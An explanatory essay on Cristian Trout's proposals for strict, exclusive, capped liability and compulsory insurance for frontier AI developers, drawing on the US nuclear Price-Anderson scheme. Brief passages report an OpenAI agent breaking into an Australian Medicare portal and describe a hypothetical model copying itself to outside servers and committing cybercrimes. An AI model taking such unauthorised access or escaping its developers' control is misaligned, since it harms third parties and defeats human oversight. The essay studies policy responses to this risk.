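# Cristian Trout on Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic AI Risk

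## What problem does Trout address, and how did nuclear power deal with it?

Cristian Trout is an AI policy researcher who works on liability and insurance for accidents that advanced AI might cause. He is mainly concerned with rare, sudden and very large accidents that might be caused by the systems of frontier developers, the companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Trout wants the law to hold these companies liable for such a catastrophe and require them to carry insurance against it. He bases his proposal on the US nuclear power industry, which has operated under rules of this kind since 1957.

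Trout has a master's degree in philosophy from the University of British Columbia. In 2024 he was an independent researcher with support from the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a nonprofit that backs work on AI safety. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, later supported him too. He is now a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), according to MATS's *Cristian Trout*, his profile at a training programme for AI safety researchers. Three papers carry most of his argument:

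- Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed nuclear-style liability and compulsory insurance for frontier developers.
- *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, a companion paper for the same 2024 workshop, dealt with losses too large for private insurers and the government's part in covering them.
- Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, set out a general account of when insurance reduces harm, and applied it to frontier AI.

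Trout's employer, AIUC, is an AI insurance startup, so it stands to gain if lawmakers make AI companies buy more insurance. Trout discloses in the 2025 article that AIUC did not fund the research. He also notes that the AI insurance then on sale, including AIUC's, covered only small to medium accidents that harm customers. The catastrophe cover he wants to make compulsory would be a different product, though an AI insurer could still hope to sell it or advise whoever did.

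### Why liability alone falls short

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, because the company pays for the harm it causes. But it can pay only what it has. In an invented example, a company with $1 billion in assets runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the company can lose no more than its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year. A safety measure that costs $2 million a year and halves the risk would be well worth having, because it would prevent $5 million of expected damage a year. But it would save the company only $500,000 a year, so a company that considers only its own finances will not buy it.

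Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might do. Such a company has too little reason to prevent that harm, and Trout cites studies of environmental accidents as strong evidence that real firms behave this way. However, he also reports that safety is cheaper for a firm close to bankruptcy, because it might have lost the money to victims anyway. This effect fades as accidents become less likely, so it helps little with rare catastrophes.

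Now suppose the company must insure against the full $10 billion. An insurer that only breaks even charges $10 million a year, or $5 million once the safety measure is in place, so spending $2 million on the measure saves the company $5 million in premiums. The company now faces a certain cost this year, which it can reduce by taking care, instead of a large, uncertain cost that might come years later or, from its point of view, never. The standard argument for making insurance compulsory is that the company would not buy this cover voluntarily, because it would be paying $10 million to shed a risk that costs it $1 million.

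This depends on the insurer being able to see the safety measure. If it cannot, the premium stays at $10 million whatever the company does, so the measure saves the company nothing, and even the $500,000 incentive it had without insurance is gone. This is moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Insurers counter it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting, setting premiums case by case, requiring precautions as a condition of cover, and refusing claims from customers who broke the terms. Trout uses the term "net regulatory effect" for cases where these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Theory does not settle how often that happens, so the nuclear record is important to his argument.

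### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s the US government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. Utilities largely refused without affordable insurance, and insurers had good reasons to stay away. As chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, Hanson (2021), in *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, approved a draft report to Congress that lists them: one accident could be catastrophic, nobody could predict losses with any confidence, there were few reactors to spread the risk over, and premium income would be small. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, produced the final version of that report, and Trout relies on it for much of his account. (He dates the first commercial licences to 1946. The draft places the start of the civilian industry in the 1950s.)

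Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to ensure that money would be available for victims and to stop the fear of enormous claims from keeping companies out of the industry. The Act channelled liability to the plant's operator, which means that the operator's cover pays the victims even if others helped cause the accident. Operators had to carry private insurance, initially $60 million, which was the most the market would supply even with insurers pooling their capacity. Beyond that, the government agreed to indemnify operators for up to $500 million of their liability. The total, $560 million, was also the liability cap, the most that victims could claim for one accident.

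In 1975 Congress added a second private layer, funded by "retrospective premiums" that reactor operators pay only after an accident. If the accident costs more than the private insurance covers, the operators of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to a limit per reactor. As the industry's own cover grew, the government reduced its indemnity to match. According to the draft that Hanson approved, federal indemnity effectively ended for large commercial reactors in November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its licence and the two private layers exceeded $560 million. It still covers small reactors and some other nuclear facilities.

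NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, of July 2025, gives the current amounts.

| Layer | Who pays, and when | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurance pool, from premiums that operators pay every year | $500 million per site |
| Retrospective premiums | All 95 reactors in the scheme, after an accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in all |
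| Surcharge | The same reactors, if a court finds that claims may exceed both layers | Up to 5% more, about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything further | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No fixed amount |

An accident with $5 billion of claims, for example, would use up the first $500 million and leave $4.5 billion, or about $47 million for each of the 95 reactors. With the surcharge included, the Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the cap at about $16.3 billion per accident. That is much more than any American nuclear accident has cost so far, but less than a tenth of the damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which passed $200 billion. Congress has nevertheless kept the system, most recently extending it to the end of 2065.

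### Insurers and inspectors

Three bodies do the practical work, and Trout's case that insurers can act as regulators leans on all of them.

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is the only provider of the first layer of cover. It is a joint underwriting association, in which several insurers, with regulators' approval, jointly cover a risk that none will cover alone. Its members are ordinary insurance companies with outside investors. ANI's nuclear engineers inspect the plants and share their recommendations with the operators. Their findings go into an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's basic premium. Trout reports that this factor correlates with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private, so ANI's engineers probably can tell safer plants from less safe ones. The correlation doesn't show that the surcharge has made any plant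 safer. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, which is small for the owner of a nuclear plant, and the surcharge is presumably smaller still.

Trout thinks the insurers have priced the risk well too. He cites a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums a rate of serious core damage of about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A 1975 government study, the Rasmussen Report, had put the rate at once in 20,000. A 1992 NRC review of actual events found a rate closer to the insurers' figure. This is impressive, but the 1981 study appeared two years after the Three Mile Island accident, so the premiums may already have reflected it. Insurers also generally charge extra for uncertainty, as Trout points out, so a high premium does not necessarily mean a good forecast. ANI's stake is also limited, because its maximum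 cover has hardly grown since 1957 after inflation.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual, meaning that it is owned by the nuclear utilities it insures. It covers damage on the site. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of such cover at each site, enough to stabilise and decontaminate a reactor after an accident, and NEIL is the only company that provides it.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the industry's self-regulatory body and does not sell insurance. It inspects plants, does research, collects good practices and gives operators report cards. It relies mostly on peer pressure, but a utility must also belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections now affect what NEIL charges.

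When one utility failed to act on INPO's warnings, INPO took the unusual step of passing them to the utility's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout takes this case from Joseph Rees's 1996 book *Hostages of Each Other*. In 2024 Trout cited it as a sign of INPO's power, but by 2025 Trout was using it to argue that industry self-regulation still needs a government agency behind it. The later reading fits the facts better, because the NRC can take away a plant's licence, and a board will find a warning much harder to ignore once the NRC has it.

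### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had the largest nuclear accident in American history. It had no detectable effects on anyone's health. The insurance system succeeded in paying victims. Money was available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families. The insurers also made up the lost wages of more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action for economic losses. They paid about $71 million in total, including $29 million in expenses. This was well within the first layer of coverage, which was $140 million according to the NRC now, or $160 million according to the draft that Hanson approved. Cleaning up the reactor cost about $973 million over some 12 years.

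The system looks much worse as a way of preventing accidents. ANI was already insuring operators against claims from the public when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Trout concedes that sceptics "have a point" here. He replies first that nobody knows how many such accidents there would have been without ANI, which is fair but supports neither side. He also argues that the accident is evidence against investor-owned insurers like ANI more than against insurance as such. NEIL and INPO were both founded after Three Mile Island, and the industry's safety record since then is widely admired. Trout concludes that mutuals do better than investor-owned insurers, especially where firms must cooperate to protect something they share.

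After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the utilities saw that they shared a reputation, and that one careless operator could turn the public and regulators against all of them. They began to police each other, and also to protect each other. When the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies started to come out, and other plant owners pressed for a settlement that ended the case abruptly. Trout uses this case to show how closely the companies' fortunes were tied. It also shows that firms with a common reputation have a reason to hide problems as well as to fix them.

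The nuclear record only weakly supports the claim about mutuals. NEIL insures the utilities' own property, while ANI insures them against claims by other people, and Trout says elsewhere that moral hazard is typically worse in the second kind of insurance. NEIL might therefore look better than ANI even if ownership made no difference. Also, after 1979 regulators became stricter, INPO began its inspections, and every operator had just seen a reactor fail. The record covers only one industry and one major accident, which is too little evidence to separate these causes.

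Trout's point about timing is stronger. From 1975 on, every operator stood to pay for every other operator's accidents, so each had a financial reason to watch the rest. Yet for four years they formed no mutual and no effective body to police themselves. Trout attributes this to the shared layer collecting money only after a disaster, whereas a mutual charges its members in advance. But the Three Mile Island accident and the advance premiums came close together, so it is hard to say which changed the operators' behaviour. Trout hopes that frontier AI developers will form a mutual before they have a disaster, which the nuclear operators failed to do.

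## Who should be liable for an AI catastrophe, and why make them insure?

In his 2024 nuclear paper, Trout proposed a special liability rule for Critical AI Occurrences (CAIOs), events in which AI caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. After a CAIO, the model's developer would have to compensate third parties, meaning victims who are not its customers. The developer's liability would be strict, so it would pay whether or not it had been careless, and exclusive, so victims could claim from nobody else. A cap would limit how much it had to pay.

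### What counts as a Critical AI Occurrence?

The definition matters because a court would have to decide whether the special rule applied before it knew whom the victims could sue. Trout suggests four kinds of criteria: the amount of money lost, the technical way the model failed, the type of threat (such as chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm), and who or what was affected (such as critical infrastructure). He doesn't settle on any of them. In his 2025 article, he classifies accidents above $100 million as catastrophic, but only for analysis, not as a proposed legal definition.

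A recent incident shows how much the choice matters. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Trout's paper came out two years before the June 2026 breach, so the application of his criteria below is not his.

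| Criterion | The Medicare breach | Is it a CAIO? |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost | Minor direct effects | No, under any threshold near $100 million |
| Technical failure | An agent accessed non-public files | Yes, if the law lists unauthorised access by an agent |
| Type of threat | A cyber intrusion | Only if the law lists cyberattacks |
| What was affected | A government health statistics portal | Only if "critical infrastructure" is read broadly |

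To apply the words "easily could have caused", a court would have to decide what else the agent might have reached and how large a part luck played in keeping the harm small. A near miss also leaves little to compensate, so calling it a CAIO would change few payments. The label might be more useful as a trigger for an investigation or a higher premium, though the paper doesn't propose this.

### Why the developer, and nobody else?

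Trout relies on earlier legal and economic research that tends to find developers to be the "least-cost avoiders", the parties who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. A developer can test, retrain or withdraw a model, while a business that uses it sees mainly its output. Users can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous and as developers come to know more about them than users do. He also argues that fairness requires someone who exposes others to far more risk than they expose him to to pay for the harm, even if he was careful. Strict liability is also more predictable, and it shortens trials because nobody has to argue about whether the developer was careful. The developer would keep only a few defences, such as that a victim wrongfully caused the harm.

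The 2025 article adds a reason for strict liability that concerns insurers. Under ordinary negligence law, courts judge a company's care largely by comparing it with industry practice. Trout points out that a single insurer covering the whole industry could then keep claims down by keeping the industry's standards low, and might even oppose safety research that would raise them. Under strict liability this would not work, because the developer pays however low the standard is.

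The argument for exclusive liability is mostly about insurance capacity. If victims could sue a developer, its cloud provider and a corporate customer over the same $3 billion accident, each company might want a $3 billion policy. Insurers can't know how a court would divide the damages, so they would have to commit capacity to all three policies. If only the developer were liable, the same capacity could support one policy of up to $9 billion. Exclusive liability also reduces litigation, since the companies would have no reason to sue each other over their shares of the damages.

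One objection to Trout's rule is that deployers, the businesses that put a model to work, lose a reason to be careful. An electricity company might give an AI agent control of its switching equipment and remove the human approvals that slow it down. If that caused a regional blackout, the developer would pay the victims. Trout answers that deployers can do less to prevent harm as AI becomes more autonomous. But removing an approval step is a deployer's decision, and it matters more when the agent is autonomous. A better reply is that his rule covers only harm to third parties, so the electricity company would still bear its own losses. Developers could also require safeguards in their contracts. In 2025 Trout left the question of who can prevent harm most cheaply to be settled elsewhere, although he saw a growing consensus that it is the developer.

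Some catastrophes may involve no deployer. One of Trout's examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues warn in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods before releasing them. The case for making the developer alone liable is strongest in these situations, because the developer is also the operator.

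Liability is harder to assign when criminals misuse a model. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to provide adequate security, and they want AI companies to remain responsible for misuse too. Trout's rule would go further than the nuclear rule and hold a developer liable even if its security was excellent, provided the law counted the attack as a CAIO.

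### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

The Price-Anderson Act makes a nuclear plant's operator responsible, not the company that designed the reactor. Trout would make the AI developer responsible, though the developer is in some ways more like the designer. Comparing the developer to a plant operator works fairly well when customers use a model over the internet, because the developer runs it on servers it controls and can change it or switch it off. The comparison works badly for open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run without the developer's knowledge.

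In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's liability is relatively clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. Exclusive liability would settle it, but it would hold the developer responsible for a product it may never have seen. The harm in this example is far too small to count as a CAIO, but a similar chain of companies could be involved in a much larger accident.

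A reactor also has a fixed site and one licensed operator, and an accident there usually has an identifiable source, whereas copies of an AI model run in many countries at once, and a flaw in one copy is likely to be in all. Tran classes nuclear accidents as low in complexity, though slow to unfold, and contrasts them with global financial crises, which spread through many connected institutions and require governments to coordinate quickly. AI could cause harms of either kind. Tran still considers strict liability and channelling worth borrowing, but expects rivalry between states to make an international scheme difficult. The Medicare breach had an American developer and an Australian victim, so an American statute alone might not have covered it.

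Strict liability does not help victims who cannot show which model caused the harm. Trout concedes that courts are unlikely to hold developers liable for many harms that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact, because causation is hard to trace. If agents from three companies together set off a market crash, it is unclear which company should bear the liability under a rule that places all of it on "the developer". Trout's proposal therefore suits accidents caused by one identifiable model, which are also the AI accidents most like a reactor accident.

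### Why cap the liability?

Bankruptcy limits what a company pays, even if its liability is unlimited. Trout would cap a developer's liability well above its likely assets and require insurance, so that victims could recover more than they would from an uninsured company with no cap. He thinks premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that AI's benefits to the rest of society justify keeping them affordable.

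He suggests that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful. He thinks that beyond some point, a larger possible bill doesn't increase spending on safety against rare disasters, presumably because developers have already bought the measures that work. A higher cap would still raise the premium, so developers would do less, for instance by building or deploying fewer models.

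The paper gives no data for this, and the $200 billion is only an example. The argument also works better for measures that make an accident less likely than for measures that limit its damage. Suppose a shutdown system would reduce the damage from an accident from $1 trillion to $300 billion. With a $200 billion cap, the developer and its insurer pay $200 billion either way, so the system saves them nothing, though it saves everyone else $700 billion. By 2025, Trout thought competition was plausibly making developers deploy their products too quickly and too widely. If he is right, a cap high enough to slow them down might be good.

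As Kierans and colleagues say of the Price-Anderson Act, a cap on liability does not limit the actual risk of harm. Someone still bears any losses above the cap.

### The four reasons of 2024

In 2024 Trout gave four reasons for requiring developers to insure, rather than simply making them liable and letting them decide whether to buy insurance. One was that developers are to some extent judgment-proof, meaning they may be unable to pay the full damages they owe.

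Another was a form of the winner's curse, in which the winner of a contest tends to be whoever misjudged most. Suppose five developers plan similar models, each with a true 1-in-100 chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and their estimates range from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000. The developer that believes 1 in 1,000 will spend the least on safety and release its models soonest, so it may well lead the market. Compulsory insurance makes that developer pay a premium this year based on the insurer's estimate instead of its own. This helps only if the insurer's estimate is more accurate, but an insurer at least loses money if it underestimates the risk.

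Trout also wanted to prevent adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy insurance, so insurers raise their prices, safer customers leave, and prices rise again. If every developer must buy, the safer ones stay in and the risk is spread more widely. But in the 2025 article, Trout cites research on consumers that found roughly the opposite pattern, with the cautious buying insurance and the overconfident going without. A mandate might then just move money from cautious buyers to reckless ones. He says it is unclear whether firms behave this way, but later argues for a mandate on the grounds that overconfident developers would not insure voluntarily. A mandate would bring in the missing customers under either pattern, but it's hard to say whether it would make insurance cheaper for careful developers.

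His last reason was that insurers would act as private regulators. They would inspect developers, fund safety research, advise on preventing losses and lobby for stricter rules. He expected this to complement government regulation.

### Could developers pay $20 billion?

In the 2025 article, Trout returned to judgment-proofness and tested whether AI developers fit the description. He based the test on how much insurance a company could buy, rather than on an estimate of how much damage AI might do. The largest property and casualty policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions of dollars, and a company that combines several might reach $20 billion at most. So he asked whether each developer would go bankrupt if it suddenly owed $20 billion.

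Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay the damages, because each had net assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions. Startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, because their revenues were small and most of their value lay in software, reputation and staff, who could leave. xAI looked safer because Elon Musk, the world's richest man, backed it. It was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could pay. They did not have the money, but investors might supply it if the accident didn't scare them off.

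Trout concluded that insurance has more to offer on other problems than on judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay all the damages it owes. He wrote that this "came as a surprise", since he had argued otherwise in 2024. His gut feeling is that neither Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, nor Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

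The finances of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two uncertain cases, have changed a great deal since then. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion.

| Company | Revenue in Trout's article | Time to take in $20 billion then | Revenue in late 2026 | Time to take in $20 billion now |
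|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $2 billion, annualised | 10 years | $17 billion in one quarter | About 3½ months |
| OpenAI | $3.7 billion in 2024 | More than 5 years | About $50 billion, annualised | About 5 months |

Despite their revenue, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could pay $20 billion out of profits. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the same quarter was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Both companies could probably raise the money or pay it over time, unless the accident also drove away their customers and investors. They now look more like the large firms in Trout's test than the small startups, which supports his revised view.

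But the test shows only that $20 billion of insurance would add little to what the largest developers already stand to lose, not that they could pay for a catastrophe. A bill of $200 billion, the figure Trout used for the cap, could well bankrupt both OpenAI and Anthropic and would badly strain some of the giants. Judgment-proofness remains a serious problem for accidents of that size, and private insurance is too small to solve it.

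### The reasons of 2025

If $20 billion of cover does little about judgment-proofness, compulsory insurance needs another justification. Trout finds four other reasons developers are less careful than they should be.

Trout starts with the race for market share. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue, and xAI at about 800 times, so they were evidently betting on a huge future market. The companies' leaders also say advanced AI could decide humanity's future, which gives them another reason to want to be first. A race like this increases total research spending but directs it towards whatever wins customers. A company has a better product to sell if it stops its chatbot from inventing facts, but it has nothing to show for preventing a disaster that was unlikely anyway. The pressure is worse for startups, because falling behind could put them out of business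 long before any catastrophe does.

As evidence, Trout cites reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after release, and that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman AI. He also cites a survey of machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which 70% said that safety research should have more or much more priority, up from 68% in the previous round. When the question gave biased AI as an example of a safety problem, the total share wanting more priority stayed the same, but fewer people chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. That is a reasonable guess, but respondents may have thought that bias already got enough attention. The survey also measures researchers' preferences rather than companies' spending,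 and it is old for such a fast-moving industry.

Safety research also benefits rivals. A company pays the full cost of a discovery, often years before it is useful, and competitors can then copy it. Economists find that such spillovers are more common with ideas and software than with physical assets. Trout accepts that this does not apply to all safety work, since some of it also improves the product. His evidence for the rest is indirect. He notes that fields such as testing models for dangerous capabilities are only a few years old, so much basic research probably remains. He doesn't measure how much research the spillovers prevent.

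The third force is a reputation that the whole industry shares. After the Fukushima disaster, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. An AI company that cuts corners keeps the savings, but a similar backlash would also hurt its competitors. The problem remains even if every developer means well. If each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

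No AI accident had tested the point about reputation when Trout wrote, but the Medicare breach now offers a small test. OpenAI's agent did minor direct damage, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a new AI safety regulator in response. OpenAI's competitors will presumably have to deal with it too. Regulators can respond to one company's mistake by supervising the others, even if customers haven't lost trust in any of them.

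Finally, Trout argues that AI founders are probably overconfident. Startup founders are unusually optimistic and tolerant of risk, venture capital rewards big bets, and no developer has yet experienced a major AI accident that might have corrected its estimates. He also returns here to the winner's curse from 2024. Yet the same founders talk openly about catastrophe. Trout himself quotes Altman warning of "lights out" for humanity, and an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 10–25% chance of disaster on the scale of human civilisation. Still, someone can believe that AI is very dangerous and also that his own company is the careful one, which is close to what Trout means by optimism. The evidence about founders is also of little use for judging Microsoft or Alphabet, which are decades old.

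With these revised reasons, Trout's case for compulsory insurance depends much more heavily on insurers acting as private regulators than it did when he relied on judgment-proofness. A premium might correct an overconfident founder's estimate of the risk. But Trout accepts that fair premiums alone would not fix the distortions of the race, because each developer would face the same trade-offs as before. Nor would a premium by itself produce research that every developer can use. To solve these problems, insurers would have to fund research and enforce safety standards themselves.

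## Would insurers make AI developers safer, and what kind of mandate would that take?

Trout's revised case depends on insurers preventing harm as well as paying for it. His 2025 article gives a two-step test for when to expect this. The first step is to work out how distorted a company's incentives are before it buys insurance. If the company already takes enough care, insurers have nothing to correct, and moral hazard can only make things worse. The second step is to ask whether insurers can correct the distortions and have a reason to try. Insurance has a net regulatory effect only if the distortions are large and insurers reduce them.

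Trout expects insurance to improve safety most when it covers rare, large accidents that harm people other than the developer's customers. Insurers can do little more to prevent small accidents that harm customers, because these already lose the developer business and happen often enough for it to learn from them. But if an AI agent shuts down a power grid, most of the victims are not the developer's customers, so they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

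For the same reason, he is skeptical of bills such as California's SB 813, which proposed private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for AI. Insurers and AI vendors already offer customers protection against small and medium accidents, and offering it lets a vendor show that its product is reliable. Since both supply and demand exist, Trout thinks it is hard to claim a serious market failure. He mentions the bill only in passing, and his argument doesn't apply to catastrophes, which these products don't cover.

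### What have insurers done elsewhere?

The evidence from pollution insurance fits Trout's expectation well. In the studies he cites, insurance against routine, small-scale pollution sometimes made firms pollute more, or at best reduced pollution slightly. Insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm. But these were separate studies of different industries, so accident size may not be the only reason for the difference.

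Trout also cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once monitored. This suggests that insurers can change behaviour as well as pick out good customers. But AI insurers have no measure of how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe that compares with a device recording how someone drives every day. Trout also cites strong evidence that car insurance creates moral hazard.

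Cyber insurance provides the worst example. After an attack, insurers sometimes supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because the findings might become evidence of negligence. This made the company harder to sue, but also less able to fix its security. Trout considers such legal manoeuvring the most severe way that regulation by insurance can fail. He recommends strict liability, which leaves less for lawyers to argue about, and laws that force companies to disclose incidents. Under strict liability, a developer could still be tempted to hide evidence that its model caused the harm.

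*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, is more optimistic about insurers' record. Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance mutual, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged people to build with brick. Later insurers funded the testing of electrical products, rated cars for crash safety and lobbied for airbags. These are real achievements, but the article leaves out the failures that Trout discusses elsewhere. It credits insurers with contributing to a 90% fall in road deaths per mile over the 20th century, when roads, medicine and traffic laws also improved. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, which is developing the better risk models for frontier AI that the article presents as missing.

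The 2025 article better explains why insurers sometimes do this work. Three car insurers with 80% of the market could agree to fund safety research much more easily than millions of drivers could. In a market split among more insurers, if one pays for research, its rivals may use the results to undercut it. Trout says such cooperation is the exception, and cites evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. He also finds that nearly all the most prominent successes involve mutuals. He therefore wants a single specialised insurer for AI catastrophes, preferably a mutual.

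### Can insurers price a catastrophe?

An insurer that misjudges a risk will also misjudge how much to spend on preventing it. Trout tests insurers' judgement partly by their loss ratios, the claims they pay divided by the premiums they earn. He puts the usual target at 40% to 60%. A ratio above 90% means premiums were too low or claims unexpectedly high, and one below 40% suggests the insurer is overcharging.

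In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion and the WannaCry attack $60 million, yet the industry's loss ratio for cyber insurance was only 32.4%. Trout takes this as evidence of good pricing, but by his own standard it suggests that insurers charged too much. The ratio was also low partly because insurers excluded many catastrophes or set low limits on coverage for them.

Loss ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the COVID-19 pandemic, which moved work onto poorly secured home computers and gave attackers new ways to exploit people's fears. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 that insurers had not anticipated, after which premiums doubled or tripled for many customers. If the surge began in 2019, the pandemic can't explain all of it.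 Attackers had also changed their methods.

Life insurers had modelled epidemics for years and came through the pandemic fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not expected long lockdowns and took heavy losses, partly because courts ruled that their policies covered the pandemic, which they thought they had excluded. Trout gives no loss ratios for these insurers or for nuclear insurers, whom he considers profitable and accurate.

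Terrorism is his clearest case of failure. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. They then excluded terrorism or raised prices enormously. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

Trout concludes that insurers handle risks well when they know about them, even if they are unsure of the odds, and badly when they have not thought of them. He adds that governments and markets missed the same dangers. The distinction is useful but easier to draw in hindsight. Before 2001, insurers knew about terrorism and had seen attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but they had not imagined one as large as September 11. AI catastrophes could be similar, since everyone has heard of them in general but nobody knows what the first one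 will look like. Trout wants insurers to search systematically for new threats, which should help, but an insurer that recognises a new danger may exclude it from coverage, as many did with the Y2K computer bug.

### What cover can AI companies buy?

Many insurers are now doing the same with AI. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank report from mid-2026, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. One insurer's proposed wording excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never use these exclusions. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its own.

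*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) compares 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It finds that insurers explicitly cover some AI losses and exclude others, while older policies may cover still others without mentioning AI. New specialists, including Armilla, Testudo and AIUC, and established insurers such as Munich Re are competing to offer explicit cover. But CSIS puts the highest limits on these specialist products at $25–50 million per customer.

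The leading developers can buy more, but not nearly enough to cover a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is at most 1.5% of the $20 billion that Trout had taken as the most any company could insure. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, and Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) describes it as the largest copyright settlement in history.

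These developments weaken Trout's claim that the market for ordinary AI accidents is working, but they don't refute it, because exclusions also create customers for specialist insurers. Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the market to meet the need for AI cover, as it has for other new kinds of liability. That is plausible for accidents frequent enough to produce data, but much less so for catastrophes, and the law has not filled the gap. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to report on risks and safeguards, but not to carry insurance. In mid-2026 CSIS still described compulsory liability insurance for AI companies as a proposal, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supports.

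### Two ways to write the mandate

Trout contrasts a version of the mandate that he thinks would achieve little with the one he wants.

| Feature | The worse mandate | The better mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| What harms | A wide range, including small accidents that harm customers | Specific catastrophes named in the law |
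| Policy limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may write many, including for catastrophes | None for the named harms, such as failures of critical infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms |
| Who may provide the cover | Almost any insurer, including a pure captive | Only insurers with high financial ratings, and no pure captives |

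A pure captive is an insurance subsidiary that insures only its parent company. If the law accepted captives, Google and Microsoft would insure themselves, and no outsider would check their judgement. Smaller developers would pay very high prices elsewhere. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also explored captives, so the mandate's rule on captives would affect nearly every leading developer.

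Under the worse mandate, several insurers would compete for many small policies. They could charge low prices to win customers, then adjust those prices as claims came in. An insurer with a $2 billion policy would have to study the risk beforehand, because its first claim might ruin it. With only a few customers, it could examine each one closely. Trout says people in the industry told him that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention.

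But insurers may refuse to sell such large policies. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects a few specialist insurers to offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. He doesn't expect the market to supply much more than $500 million. Insurers have almost no claims data or court rulings to work from, the technology changes quickly, and there are only a few developers to share the cost. OpenAI's $300 million of cover is consistent with his estimate, although it is for AI risks in general.

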